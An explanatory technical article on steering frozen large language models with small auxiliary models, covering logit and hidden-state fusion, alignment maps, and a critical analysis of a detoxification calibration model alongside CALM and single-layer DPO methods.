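# Correcting and steering a large language model with a small auxiliary model

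## Where a small model can act on a large one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Developers usually change its behavior by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on new examples. This alters some or all of its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Other methods use a second, much smaller model. The small model can add to the large model's internal vectors, shift its next-word probabilities, rewrite its answers, adjust the confidence it reports, or supply the labels it trains on. All of these except supplying labels can leave the large model's weights *frozen*, or unchanged.

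One reason to steer a large model with a small one is to avoid fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for every model and every new task. *Technical Report* (Zeldes, Padnos and colleagues, 2020) describes how fine-tuning can also fail, with the model either forgetting skills it had or proving too rigid to learn the new task. A small model trained once could serve many large ones. *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (Tian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) claims this for a three-layer model attached to four different large models. Many customers can't fine-tune the large model at all, because they reach it only through a provider's interface, without access to its weights.

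The other reason is oversight. People may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, on work they cannot fully check. Researchers can study a version of this problem now by having a small model supervise a large one on tasks with known answers. For oversight, the small model has to help even where the large model is more capable. That is a higher bar than for saving money, where the small model only has to be good at one narrow correction and may well be better at it than the large model.

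### From one token to the next

*Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin, uses the text "So long and thanks for" as its running example. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. An embedding matrix then supplies one vector for each token, called its *embedding*. The length of that vector, $d$, is the model's width, and 4,096 is a common width for models with around seven billion weights.

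The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward step processes the result. Each step adds its output to the existing vector. Each layer preserves the vector's width, so designers can stack many layers; the companion chapter *Transformers* gives a range from 12 to 96 and beyond. A token's vector after a given layer is called a *hidden state*.

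After the last layer comes the *output head*, a matrix that turns the final hidden state of the last token into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. Many models reuse the embedding matrix $E$ here, so that the logits are $u = hE^\top$ and each token's score is the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ with that token's embedding. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

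$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}}$$

In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, the vocabulary has four words. The softmax turns the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It can also divide the logits by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

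Now suppose a small model adds 1.0 to the logit for "the" and leaves the other three alone. The probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.57, and "all" drops to 0.28. No weight in the large model has changed. The usual measure of how far such a change moves a distribution $p$ to a new one $q$ is the *KL divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and about 0.12 in this example. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping $p$ and $q$ gives a different number. To keep a model close to the original while training it on a new behaviour, researchers often reward the behaviour and subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model.

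*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a real text of $n$ tokens. It is the probability the model gives the whole text, raised to the power $-1/n$. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, so lower is better. If perplexity jumps after an intervention, the intervention has probably made the model less fluent. Perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing it only between models that use the same tokenizer.

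### Five places to intervene

| Place | What the small model supplies | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | A vector to add or blend in | Reading and writing hidden states during generation, which in practice means having the weights |
| Logits | An adjustment to each token's score | The logits at every step, or a provider's setting for biasing them |
| Finished text | A corrected answer | Text only |
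| Reported confidence | A better estimate of the chance that the answer is right | Text only, or logits or hidden states, depending on the method |
| Training signal | Labels or scores for the large model to learn from | Weights that the developer can update, or a provider's fine-tuning service |

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) studies interventions on the hidden state $h$ just before the output head, the last point at which a hidden state can be changed. If the head computes $Wh + b$, adding a vector $u$ to $h$ changes the logits to $(Wh + b) + Wu$, which is the same as adding $Wu$ to the logits directly. This can't produce every possible logit adjustment, because $u$ has only $d$ entries, where $d$ is the dimension of $h$, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands. The ideal adjustment for a given goal is generally not one that $u$ can produce. A vector added at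 an earlier layer passes through all the later ones, so its effect on the logits has no such simple formula.

It matters whether one can read a large model's logits, write to them, or both, a distinction that *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) draws. Zeldes and colleagues' method, Auxiliary Tuning, adds a small model's logits to the large model's over the full vocabulary at every step. Anyone who runs their own copy of the large model can do this, but customers of a commercial interface mostly cannot. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log-probabilities, and those endpoints return them only for the top 5 to 20 tokens.

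Access to the log-probabilities of the best closed models has also narrowed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI returned the top 20 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but at most 5, and only in some configurations, for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Google stopped offering them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

Some providers still let customers add biases to a model's logits without showing them all the logits. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learn a single vector of biases, one number per token in the vocabulary, and add it at every step. They need the probability of each token the model samples while they collect data, but no weights, gradients or hidden states. The vector is the same in every context, so it can favour words that wrap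 up an answer, for example, but it cannot favour the necessary steps of a proof over the unnecessary ones. A small model that reads the context can make that kind of distinction, but it has to run alongside the large one for every token. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes this extra computation in older methods of this type.

A small model that rewrites finished text works with any large model, closed or open, but it has the least information to work with, because it sees only the chosen words and not how probable the alternatives were. Correcting reported confidence changes only the number attached to the answer. Unlike the other methods in the table, supplying the training signal uses the small model only before deployment. What the small model contributed, including its mistakes, remains in the large model's weights.

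### Same width, different coordinates

Adding one model's numbers to another's makes sense only if corresponding numbers represent the same things. Logits meet this condition when the models share a tokenizer, because both models then score the same tokens in the same order. Their hidden widths can still differ, as they can in Auxiliary Tuning.

Hidden states are harder to combine across models. Two models' hidden states can be added if they have the same width, which is common. In the table of models in Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct all have hidden states of 4,096 numbers. But the 17th number in one model need not play the same role as the 17th in another.

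The reason is a symmetry that lets us rotate a model's hidden states without changing its outputs. If we rotate all of a trained model's embeddings by the same matrix $R$ and adjust the other weights to match, the rotation cancels at the output head, since $(hR)(ER)^\top = hRR^\top E^\top = hE^\top$. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the cancellation works through the whole network, including the normalization steps. The training objective depends only on the model's outputs, so it is the same for every orientation.

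Separately trained models end up with their hidden states in different orientations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) trained copies of a tiny network, of width 64, on strings of nested brackets, starting each copy from different random weights. Using one copy's hidden states directly to predict another's gave an explained variance between −1.53 and −0.58, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Fitting a rotation between the copies raised this to between 0.965 and 0.987. The fitted rotations looked like random draws, both in the tiny network and in the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70m. The mismatch appeared whether or not the copies shared their input and output weights.

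That last finding suggests that shared embeddings don't determine a model's coordinates, but they do give a small model a head start in training. Tian and colleagues gave their small model the same width as the large models, 4,096, and took its initial embeddings from Llama 2 7B Chat, so that its training could focus on removing toxicity instead of learning the language from scratch. Even so, when they injected its output without first aligning it, perplexity rose in all four large models and toxicity rose in three.

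The remedy is an *alignment map*, a matrix fitted to carry vectors from one model's space into the other's. In principle, this map may need to stretch and shear as well as rotate, because standard training determines hidden states only up to an invertible linear map, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out. In that paper's experiments on language and image models, though, a plain rotation recovered 81–92% of the steering effect that the best linear map achieved. The orientation may not be wholly arbitrary either. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares pairs of language models coordinate by coordinate on 627 sentences while gradually rotating one of them, and argues that independently trained models partly share their axes. The alignment step is still needed because the axes agree only in part.

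### Two meanings of "calibration"

Tian and colleagues call their small network a *calibration model* because it corrects a large model's output; the term does not refer to confidence here.

*Confidence calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model is well calibrated at 80% confidence if 80 of every 100 answers it gives at that level are correct. The standard measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, then averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy. In an example from Hsiao that uses no second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether texts were faithful to their sources and stated its confidence each time. A prompt that warned it about overconfidence and told it to argue both sides before judging reduced this error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Since a prompt is easy to add, a small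 module that corrects confidence ought to do better than a prompt to be worth using.

### What counts as reliable

A method is reliable only if its effect is larger than noise and larger than the effect of a random intervention. The effect must also hold on new data and new models, and the method must do little damage elsewhere. The best illustrations come from work on *steering directions*, vectors that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. These directions came from the large model's own hidden states, without a small model, but the same checks apply to methods that use one.

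Even the raw outputs are noisy. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks, and the returned log-probabilities varied between requests. A small average improvement reported without a confidence interval is therefore weak evidence of a real gain.

A steering method needs to be compared with a random direction as well as with no intervention, because pushing a model in any direction can change its behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. At the lower of those strengths, the real direction still beat the random one by 24 points upwards and 18 downwards.

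A random direction can also be too easy to beat. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, note that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any direction of interest. They made the comparison fairer by tuning every vector to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated text. They also added a harder control by rebuilding the direction from the same pairs of examples, but randomly flipping which example in each pair counted as positive. In Qwen3-14B, a direction against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, beat all 320 random vectors. It lost to 4 of the 320 flipped versions and missed the threshold set in advance, so the verdict can depend heavily on the control. This failure does not show that the direction was meaningless, because all four versions that beat it pointed in nearly the same direction.

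Steering directions often transfer more easily to new data than to new formats. Raj tuned directions for seven behaviours in four models and then froze the settings. The average gain in the probability of the target answer was 0.125 on the tuning data and 0.124 on fresh data. Averages can hide failures on individual inputs, however. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant portion of inputs. Raj's directions worked on multiple-choice questions, but in free-form answers the hallucination direction slightly raised the hallucination score whether he added or subtracted it.

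Raj's procedure worked in all four models, but he extracted new directions for each one. The best layers were about a third to halfway up in three of the models and about two-thirds up in Qwen2.5. If a small model is meant to serve many large ones, the trained part itself must also transfer.

More settings failed the check for damage to the model's other abilities than any other check. Raj allowed each intervention to lower scores by at most 3 percentage points on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Of 55 settings that met this limit during tuning, 40 remained effective and preserved the model's abilities on new questions. The same interventions lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test that was not one of the protected benchmarks. With only 64 questions in that test, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases.

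## A calibration model fused into the last layer

Tian and colleagues' calibration model runs alongside a large model and mixes its final hidden state into the large model's, just before the output head. Its purpose is *detoxification*, making a model less likely to write insults, threats and other abusive text. Developers can already retrain a model on clean data, prompt it to write safely or edit its weights, but Tian and colleagues argue that these methods require a lot of computation, lack robustness and often make the model less fluent.

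The whole intervention fits in one line of algebra, so one can derive what it does to next-token probabilities before looking at any measurements.

### Training and attaching the small model

The small model is a Transformer like the large model, Llama 2 7B, but it has three layers instead of 32. Tian and colleagues trained it on WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 examples for safety training. According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, it covers plain harmful requests and adversarial ones, which use tricks to get past a model's safeguards. Other language models wrote the adversarial requests, so these don't fully resemble what real users type.

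Three layers still make a fairly big model, because each layer is as wide as the large model's. If the small model keeps Llama 2's feed-forward width of 11,008, each layer has about 202 million weights, with 67 million in the attention step and 135 million in the feed-forward step. Three layers have 607 million weights, and the embedding matrix for 32,000 tokens adds 131 million. A separate output head, if there is one, adds another 131 million. The total is between 0.74 and 0.87 billion weights, or 11–13% of Llama 2 7B. Running the small model adds roughly 9% to the computation for each token, since the combined system needs only the large model's output head.

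The next step is to fit the alignment map, here a matrix $A$ of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. Tian and colleagues fit it on tokens that appear in both vocabularies. Call a token's embedding $e_T(w)$ in the small model and $e_B(w)$ in the large one. The training method is *negative sampling*, which comes from early work on word embeddings. For each token $w$, it draws ten other tokens $w_1, \dots, w_{10}$ at random as wrong answers. In its standard form, the loss is:

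$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\sum_{w}\Big[\log\sigma\big(e_B(w)^\top A\,e_T(w)\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{10}\log\sigma\big(-e_B(w_k)^\top A\,e_T(w)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the mapped vector $A\,e_T(w)$ has a large positive dot product with the large model's embedding of the same token. The other ten terms are small when the mapped vector's dot products with the embeddings of the wrong tokens are strongly negative. So $A$ learns to make each token recognizable among random alternatives.

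During generation, both models read the same text. The large model produces its final hidden state $h_B$, the small model produces $h_T$, and the system replaces $h_B$ with a weighted average:

$$h = \alpha A h_T + (1-\alpha)\,h_B, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The large model's output head then works as usual, and both models take the chosen token as input before the next step. The small model needs training only once, but each new large model needs its own $A$. This adds little work, since $A$ has only 17 million entries.

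### What the fusion does to the logits

Llama models *normalize* the final hidden state before passing it to the output head. They divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiply each entry by a learned constant. The fusion formula could apply before or after this step, and its effect depends on the order.

Suppose the fusion comes after normalization. The output head is a matrix $W$ with no added constant, so the new logits are:

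$$W h = 0.1\,W A h_T + 0.9\,W h_B$$

The term $W h_B$ is the large model's own set of logits, and $W A h_T$ is a second set, computed by applying the large model's head to the small model's mapped state. The fusion is therefore a weighted average of two sets of logits, so each token's new probability is proportional to $p_B(w)^{0.9}\,p_T(w)^{0.1}$, where $p_B$ and $p_T$ are the softmax of each set on its own. The method is similar to those that do arithmetic on the logits of several models, except that here the small model's logits are computed with the large model's output head.

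Multiplying the large model's logits by 0.9 is the same as dividing them by 1.11, so the fusion also raises the temperature to about 1.11. In the four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, this alone lowers the probability of "all" from 0.443 to 0.425 and raises that of "that" from 0.081 to 0.092. The change is small but applies at every token, and it is unrelated to toxicity. If the program always picks the most probable token, this temperature change has no effect, because scaling all the logits leaves their order unchanged. If the program samples, the fair baseline is the large model alone at a temperature of 1.11.

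With weights of 0.1 for the small model and 0.9 for the large one, the small model can change close decisions but rarely confident ones, unless its logits are very large. To make two tokens equally likely, the gap between their logits in the small model must be nine times the gap in the large model, in the opposite direction. In the example, the large model's logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than its logit for "the", so the small model's logit for "the" has to be 2.7 higher than its logit for "all". If the small model scored "the" at 4 and the other three words at 0, it would give "the" a probability of 95% on its own, but fusion would raise "the" only from 33% to 42%, just enough to overtake "all". If the large model makes one word ten times as likely as another, the small model would have to make the second a billion times as likely as the first to even them out.

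Now suppose the fusion comes before normalization. *Normalizing* a vector this way gives the same result however long the vector is, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows, so the factor of 0.9 drops out:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(0.9\,h_B + 0.1\,A h_T) = \mathrm{Norm}\!\left(h_B + \tfrac{1}{9}\,A h_T\right)$$

The rise in temperature almost disappears. If $A h_T$ were as long as $h_B$ and perpendicular to it, the sum would be only 0.6% longer than $h_B$, and normalization would shrink the large model's own logits by the same 0.6%. The effect in this case depends on the length of $A h_T$ relative to $h_B$. If the large model's unnormalized state is much longer, the small model contributes almost nothing.

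The first case looks more likely. In standard code for Llama models, such as that of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the model normalizes its hidden states before returning them, and the output head acts on them directly. Mixing in a second vector between these two steps therefore gives the average of logits, along with the higher temperature.

### Only one model improved clearly

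Tian and colleagues tested the method on four large models, all derived from Llama 2 7B. They used the 1,199 prompts in the challenge subset of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for a model to continue. The openings in this subset are known to draw highly toxic continuations. Continuing them is a different task from the one in the small model's training data, which deals with harmful requests.

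Average toxicity fell in all four models, but by very different amounts. Each row below is one large model, and lower scores are better.

| Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Drop | Largest spread at which the drop is two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.59 | 41.07 | 0.52 | 9.0 |
| 39.15 | 38.56 | 0.59 | 10.2 |
| 46.18 | 46.17 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 41.87 | 38.59 | 3.28 | 56.8 |

Tian and colleagues give no error bars, but the number of prompts allows a rough check. Each prompt has one score before the intervention and one after. The last column gives the largest standard deviation of the changes in score, in points, at which the average drop would still be at least two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

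The first two drops pass the test only if the standard deviation of the changes is about 9 or 10 points or less, which is a demanding condition. If the continuation of one prompt in 30 became 50 points more or less toxic and the others kept the same score, the standard deviation would already be 9.1. The third drop is effectively no change. The fourth would fail the test only if a prompt's score before the intervention barely predicted its score after, so it is probably real.

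A second comparison comes from *DeTox*, in which Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2024) used the same prompts to test a method that edits a model's weights. They ran it three times on different random samples of training data, and the standard deviation of the toxicity scores ranged from 0.7 to 2.3 points across five models. Three of the four drops in the table are smaller than 0.7 points. The comparison is loose because the amount of noise differs between methods, but it shows how much repeating an experiment with new training data can change a toxicity score.

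Toxicity scores also need a check on fluency, because a broken model may write little that is toxic. When Uppaal and colleagues left out a step that protects common words, GPT-2 Medium's toxicity fell from 48% to 10%, but its perplexity rose from 30 to 95 and its text became nonsense. Tian and colleagues also measured perplexity, and found that adding the small model's state without $A$ raised it in all four models and raised toxicity in three.

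That result shows that $A$ matters, but not why. Multiplying by $A$ changes both the direction and the length of the small model's vector. $A$ may point the vector towards non-toxic words, or it may shrink the vector until it does little harm. Shrinking it would leave the large model close to where it started, and three of the four models did stay close to their starting points.

The single clear improvement could come from the small model's knowledge of safe text, from the higher temperature if the program sampled its tokens, or from a disturbance that happened to suit the large model. Testing a random vector of the same length as $A h_T$ would separate these explanations, but Tian and colleagues did not include this control. They also did not compare their method with any other way of reducing toxicity.

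The two example outputs that Tian and colleagues print end in the same phrase, although the prompts differ. This could happen if $A h_T$ barely depends on the text, in which case the fusion adds a bias to each token's logit that is nearly the same at every step. Cohen and colleagues' method does this deliberately, with a single learned vector and no small model. Two examples are far too few to settle the matter, but one could easily test it by replacing the small model with the average of $A h_T$ over many texts. If toxicity fell by as much, the three layers would be unnecessary.

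Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are moderate but argue that they still show the approach is feasible. That is a reasonable conclusion from the model that improved by 3.28 points, but the other three give it little support. All four derive from the same earlier model, so their uneven results also make it less likely that one small model will work equally well with every model it is attached to.

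### Fitted on embeddings, applied to hidden states

One reason for the weak results may be that Tian and colleagues fit $A$ on input embeddings but apply it to final hidden states.

This would work perfectly if the two models were identical except for a rotation of all their hidden states, because the rotation that matched their input embeddings would also match their final hidden states. But a three-layer model trained on safety data and a 32-layer model trained on general text compute different things, so they differ by much more than a rotation.

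The small model's starting point makes this worse. Its embeddings began as a copy of Llama 2 7B Chat's, and the four large models are related to that model. Unless training changed the embeddings a lot, the small and large models' input embeddings are probably still similar, so $A$ has little to correct at the input. The important differences arise in later layers, and the fitting procedure uses no data from them.

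Input embeddings and final hidden states also serve different purposes. An input embedding has to be useful to the first layer, while a final hidden state has to produce the right dot products with the rows of the output head. Some models use one matrix as both the input embeddings and the output head, but Llama 2 7B has separate ones. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine similarity between each token's input and output vectors in models with separate matrices. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.012 in a version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. Fitting the best linear map between the two matrices raised it only to 0.574 and 0.518.

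This matters most if the small model uses its embedding matrix as its output head. Training would then align its final hidden states with vectors that started as Llama's *input* embeddings. The large model's output head needs different hidden states, and a map between two sets of input embeddings would not produce them. If the small model instead started with a copy of Llama's output head, its final hidden states would be much closer to those the large model's head can use.

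Treating the two spaces as one can go wrong, as experiments on a different problem show. A method called Coconut lets a model reason without writing words by feeding its final hidden state back in as the next input embedding. In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) compared Coconut with ordinary written reasoning on four sets of mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate input and output matrices, average accuracy was 41.5% with Coconut and 61.7% with written reasoning. In two smaller Llama models that use one matrix for both, Coconut trailed by 4.7 and 0.2 points. The models also differ in size, so the separate matrices may not fully explain the 8B model's larger gap, but adding a small adapter between the two spaces helped that model.

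A linear map can also fail on vectors unlike those it was fitted on. In the speech recognition experiments in *Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026), maps fitted on vocabulary tokens never gave usable results on a speech adapter's output, but a map fitted on that output did. The corresponding fix here would be to run both models on the same ordinary text and fit $A$ on the resulting pairs of final hidden states. The text would have to be harmless, because if it included toxic passages, $A$ would learn to turn the small model's safe predictions back into the large model's toxic ones.

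The loss also doesn't determine how long the mapped vectors should be. Suppose $A$ already gives a token a dot product of 2 with its match and −2 with each of ten wrong tokens. The loss for that token is about 1.40. Doubling $A$ changes the dot products to 4 and −4 and cuts the loss to 0.20, even though no vector has changed direction. Once $A$ separates matching tokens from wrong ones, larger entries keep lowering the loss, and the final scale depends on details such as how long training runs. The small model's influence is the product of $\alpha$ and that scale. A setting of $\alpha = 0.1$ could therefore have a strong effect in one large model and a negligible one in another, which might explain part of the spread in the results. Comparing the lengths of $A h_T$ and $h_B$ in each of the four models would show whether it does.

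### Other methods reduce toxicity by more

The small effects would matter less if toxicity were simply hard to reduce in models of this size. Work on similar models suggests otherwise.

Uppaal and colleagues' method, ProFS, uses no second model. It records the large model's hidden states for pairs of sentences, one toxic and one not. The differences between the two states in a pair reflect toxicity, but also common words that the model needs. ProFS removes the part associated with common words and finds the few directions that account for most of what remains. It then edits the weights in the upper layers so that their outputs have no component along those directions.

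With 500 pairs, ProFS lowered toxicity in Mistral 7B from 42.5% to 30.4%, while perplexity rose from 7.5 to 8.0. Toxicity fell by 8 points in GPT-J, which has six billion weights, but by only 3 points in OPT 6.7B, so even a stronger method's effect varies a good deal between models. Its smallest drop is still about as large as the largest of Tian and colleagues' four drops. The edit took 16 seconds on one graphics processor for GPT-2 Medium, and it adds no computation when the model runs afterwards. A calibration model needs its own training run and extra computation for every token, but it leaves the large model's weights unchanged, so a developer can switch the correction off or adjust $\alpha$ at any time.

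Small models can also do much better than this. In *From Chaos to Cure*, Shang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a corrector from Llama 3.2 1B, which is only slightly larger than the calibration model. They trained it on pairs of original and cleaned-up prompts and responses to replace the toxic parts of a prompt and then correct the large model's response to fit. Because the corrector works on text instead of hidden states, it needs no alignment map and can work with models that have other tokenizers and widths.

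Shang and colleagues scored each prompt by the most toxic of 25 continuations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over 10,000 prompts. Their corrector lowered the average from 0.571 to 0.223 in Llama 2 7B. DExperts, an older method that adjusts the large model's logits with a pair of small models, lowered it to 0.311. Without retraining, the same corrector lowered the average from 0.644 to 0.239 in OPT 6.7B and from 0.589 to 0.226 in Mistral 7B. Its gains were far more even across these three model families than the calibration model's gains were across the models it was tested on.

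The scores are not directly comparable with Tian and colleagues' because the prompts and the measure differ. The corrector's task is also easier in one respect, because it can change the toxic prompt itself, whereas the calibration model has to steer the continuation of a prompt that stays toxic. Shang and colleagues cite the calibration model as related work but don't include it among the ten methods they compare with their own. They group it with methods that adjust the large model's output during generation, and say such methods can pull the text away from the prompt's meaning.

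## Small parts trained together with the frozen large model

Tian and colleagues trained their calibration model separately and fitted the alignment map afterwards, so no training step measured the combined system's output. The alternative is to train the small part while it is connected to the frozen large model. The training program runs the two together, computes a loss from the combined output, and works backwards to find how each weight in the small part affected that loss.

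Training the small part together with the frozen large model makes a separate alignment step unnecessary. If the small part's output has the wrong direction or length for the layer that receives it, the loss is high and training corrects the output. The drawback is that the small part learns to fit one particular large model.

In *LLM Augmented LLMs*, Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024) built CALM, an early design of this kind. It joins a large general model to a small specialist model, both frozen and both from Google's PaLM 2 family. After every fourth layer of the small model, a trained matrix converts the hidden states to the large model's width. A trained *cross-attention* step then lets each token in the large model draw on the converted states, and CALM adds the result to the large model's hidden state.

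In the cleanest test, the small model had memorized a number for each of 25,000 short strings but could barely do arithmetic. The large model could do arithmetic but had not been trained on the strings. Together they solved 84.3% of arithmetic problems written with the strings, while the small model alone solved 0.7% and the large model alone solved none. The examples used to train the combination covered only a fifth of the strings.

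On more natural tasks, some of the gain did not depend on the small model's specialist training. A small model specialized in rare languages improved translation into English for 175 of 192 languages, while one with random weights improved it for only 43. On the programming test HumanEval, however, a code specialist raised the large model's score from 16.4% to 22.5%, and a small model with random weights raised it to 20.1%. More than half of that gain therefore required only the newly trained connections. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the specialist and not from the added weights, which fits the translation results better than the HumanEval result.

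### One extra layer and a dial

The small part can be a single added layer rather than a second model. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, copy the large model's first layer, put the copy in front of the original, and train only the copy. Before training, they set two of the copy's matrices to zero, so the copy passes every embedding through unchanged and the system behaves exactly like the original model. In Llama 3.1 8B, this means training about 2% of the weights.

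The training data consists of prompts with two responses each, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The loss is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a standard way to train on such pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ is the model with the new layer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model without it. The loss falls when the new layer raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

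During generation, the text goes through the frozen layers twice, once with the new layer in front and once without it. This gives two sets of logits, which the program mixes using a dial $\lambda$:

$$u = \lambda\,u_{\text{new}} + (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{ref}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the output is the original model's, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the trained model's. Values above 1 move the output further in the same direction. If the original model gives two tokens equal probability and the trained one makes the first three times as likely as the second, the ratio is 9 to 1 at $\lambda = 2$ and about 1.7 to 1 at $\lambda = 0.5$.

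The dial has a theoretical basis. Training with a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ has a known best solution, $\pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing the penalty by $\lambda$ changes the solution to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the same mixture as in the formula for $u$. So setting the dial to 2 approximates retraining with half the penalty, but not exactly, because the identity holds for whole responses and the program applies it one token at a time.

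Zhu and colleagues tested four models, which they first fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, as judged by Qwen2.5 72B Instruct. The last column shows results for DPO applied to all the model's weights.

| Large model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 | Full DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.0 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 17.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
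| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 29.8 | 34.3 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.8 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 45.5 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the single layer comes within two points of full DPO in every model. All four models improve by at least nine points, whereas the calibration model clearly improved only one of the four models it was tested on.

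The further gains above $\lambda = 1$ are harder to interpret, because judges tend to favour long answers. AlpacaEval 2, a similar test, gives win rates with and without a correction for length. When $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 2 in Llama 3.2 3B, the Arena-Hard score nearly doubles. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rises from 11.9% to 14.9% without the correction, but only from 11.5% to 12.0% with it, so much of the apparent improvement may come from longer answers.

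Raising $\lambda$ to 2 also lowered both models' accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 82.2% at $\lambda = 0$ to 72.7% at 1 and 65.5% at 2. Llama 3.1 8B first rose from 57.0% to 60.7%, then fell to 54.7%. Zhu and colleagues describe the loss of reasoning ability as slight, which is fair for Qwen's two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but not for its 17-point drop in mathematics.

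Qwen2.5 7B also got worse at follow-up questions. On the second turn of MT-Bench conversations, its score out of 10 fell from 7.0 at $\lambda = 0$ to 6.7 at 1 and 5.6 at 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the preference data, which contains only single-turn exchanges. That can't be the whole explanation, because full DPO on the same data raised the score to 7.8. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, a later paper by some of the same researchers (Zhu, Xie and colleagues), reports that mixing the logits of two complete models, the original and the one trained with full DPO, gave 8.3 at $\lambda = 2$. Extrapolation alone therefore doesn't harm second-turn answers in this model. The weakness seems to come from making the whole change in one layer. Users can work around it by lowering $\lambda$ after the first answer. Using 2 for the first turn and 0.3 for the second gave 7.7.

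Results depend heavily on which layer is trained. When Zhu and colleagues trained just one of Llama 3.1 8B's existing layers, the Arena-Hard score was about 25% for the bottom layer and 8% for the top one. This may also help explain why a calibration model attached after the last layer achieved so little, though retraining a layer differs from mixing in another model's state. Adding two or three new layers at the bottom worked no better than adding one.

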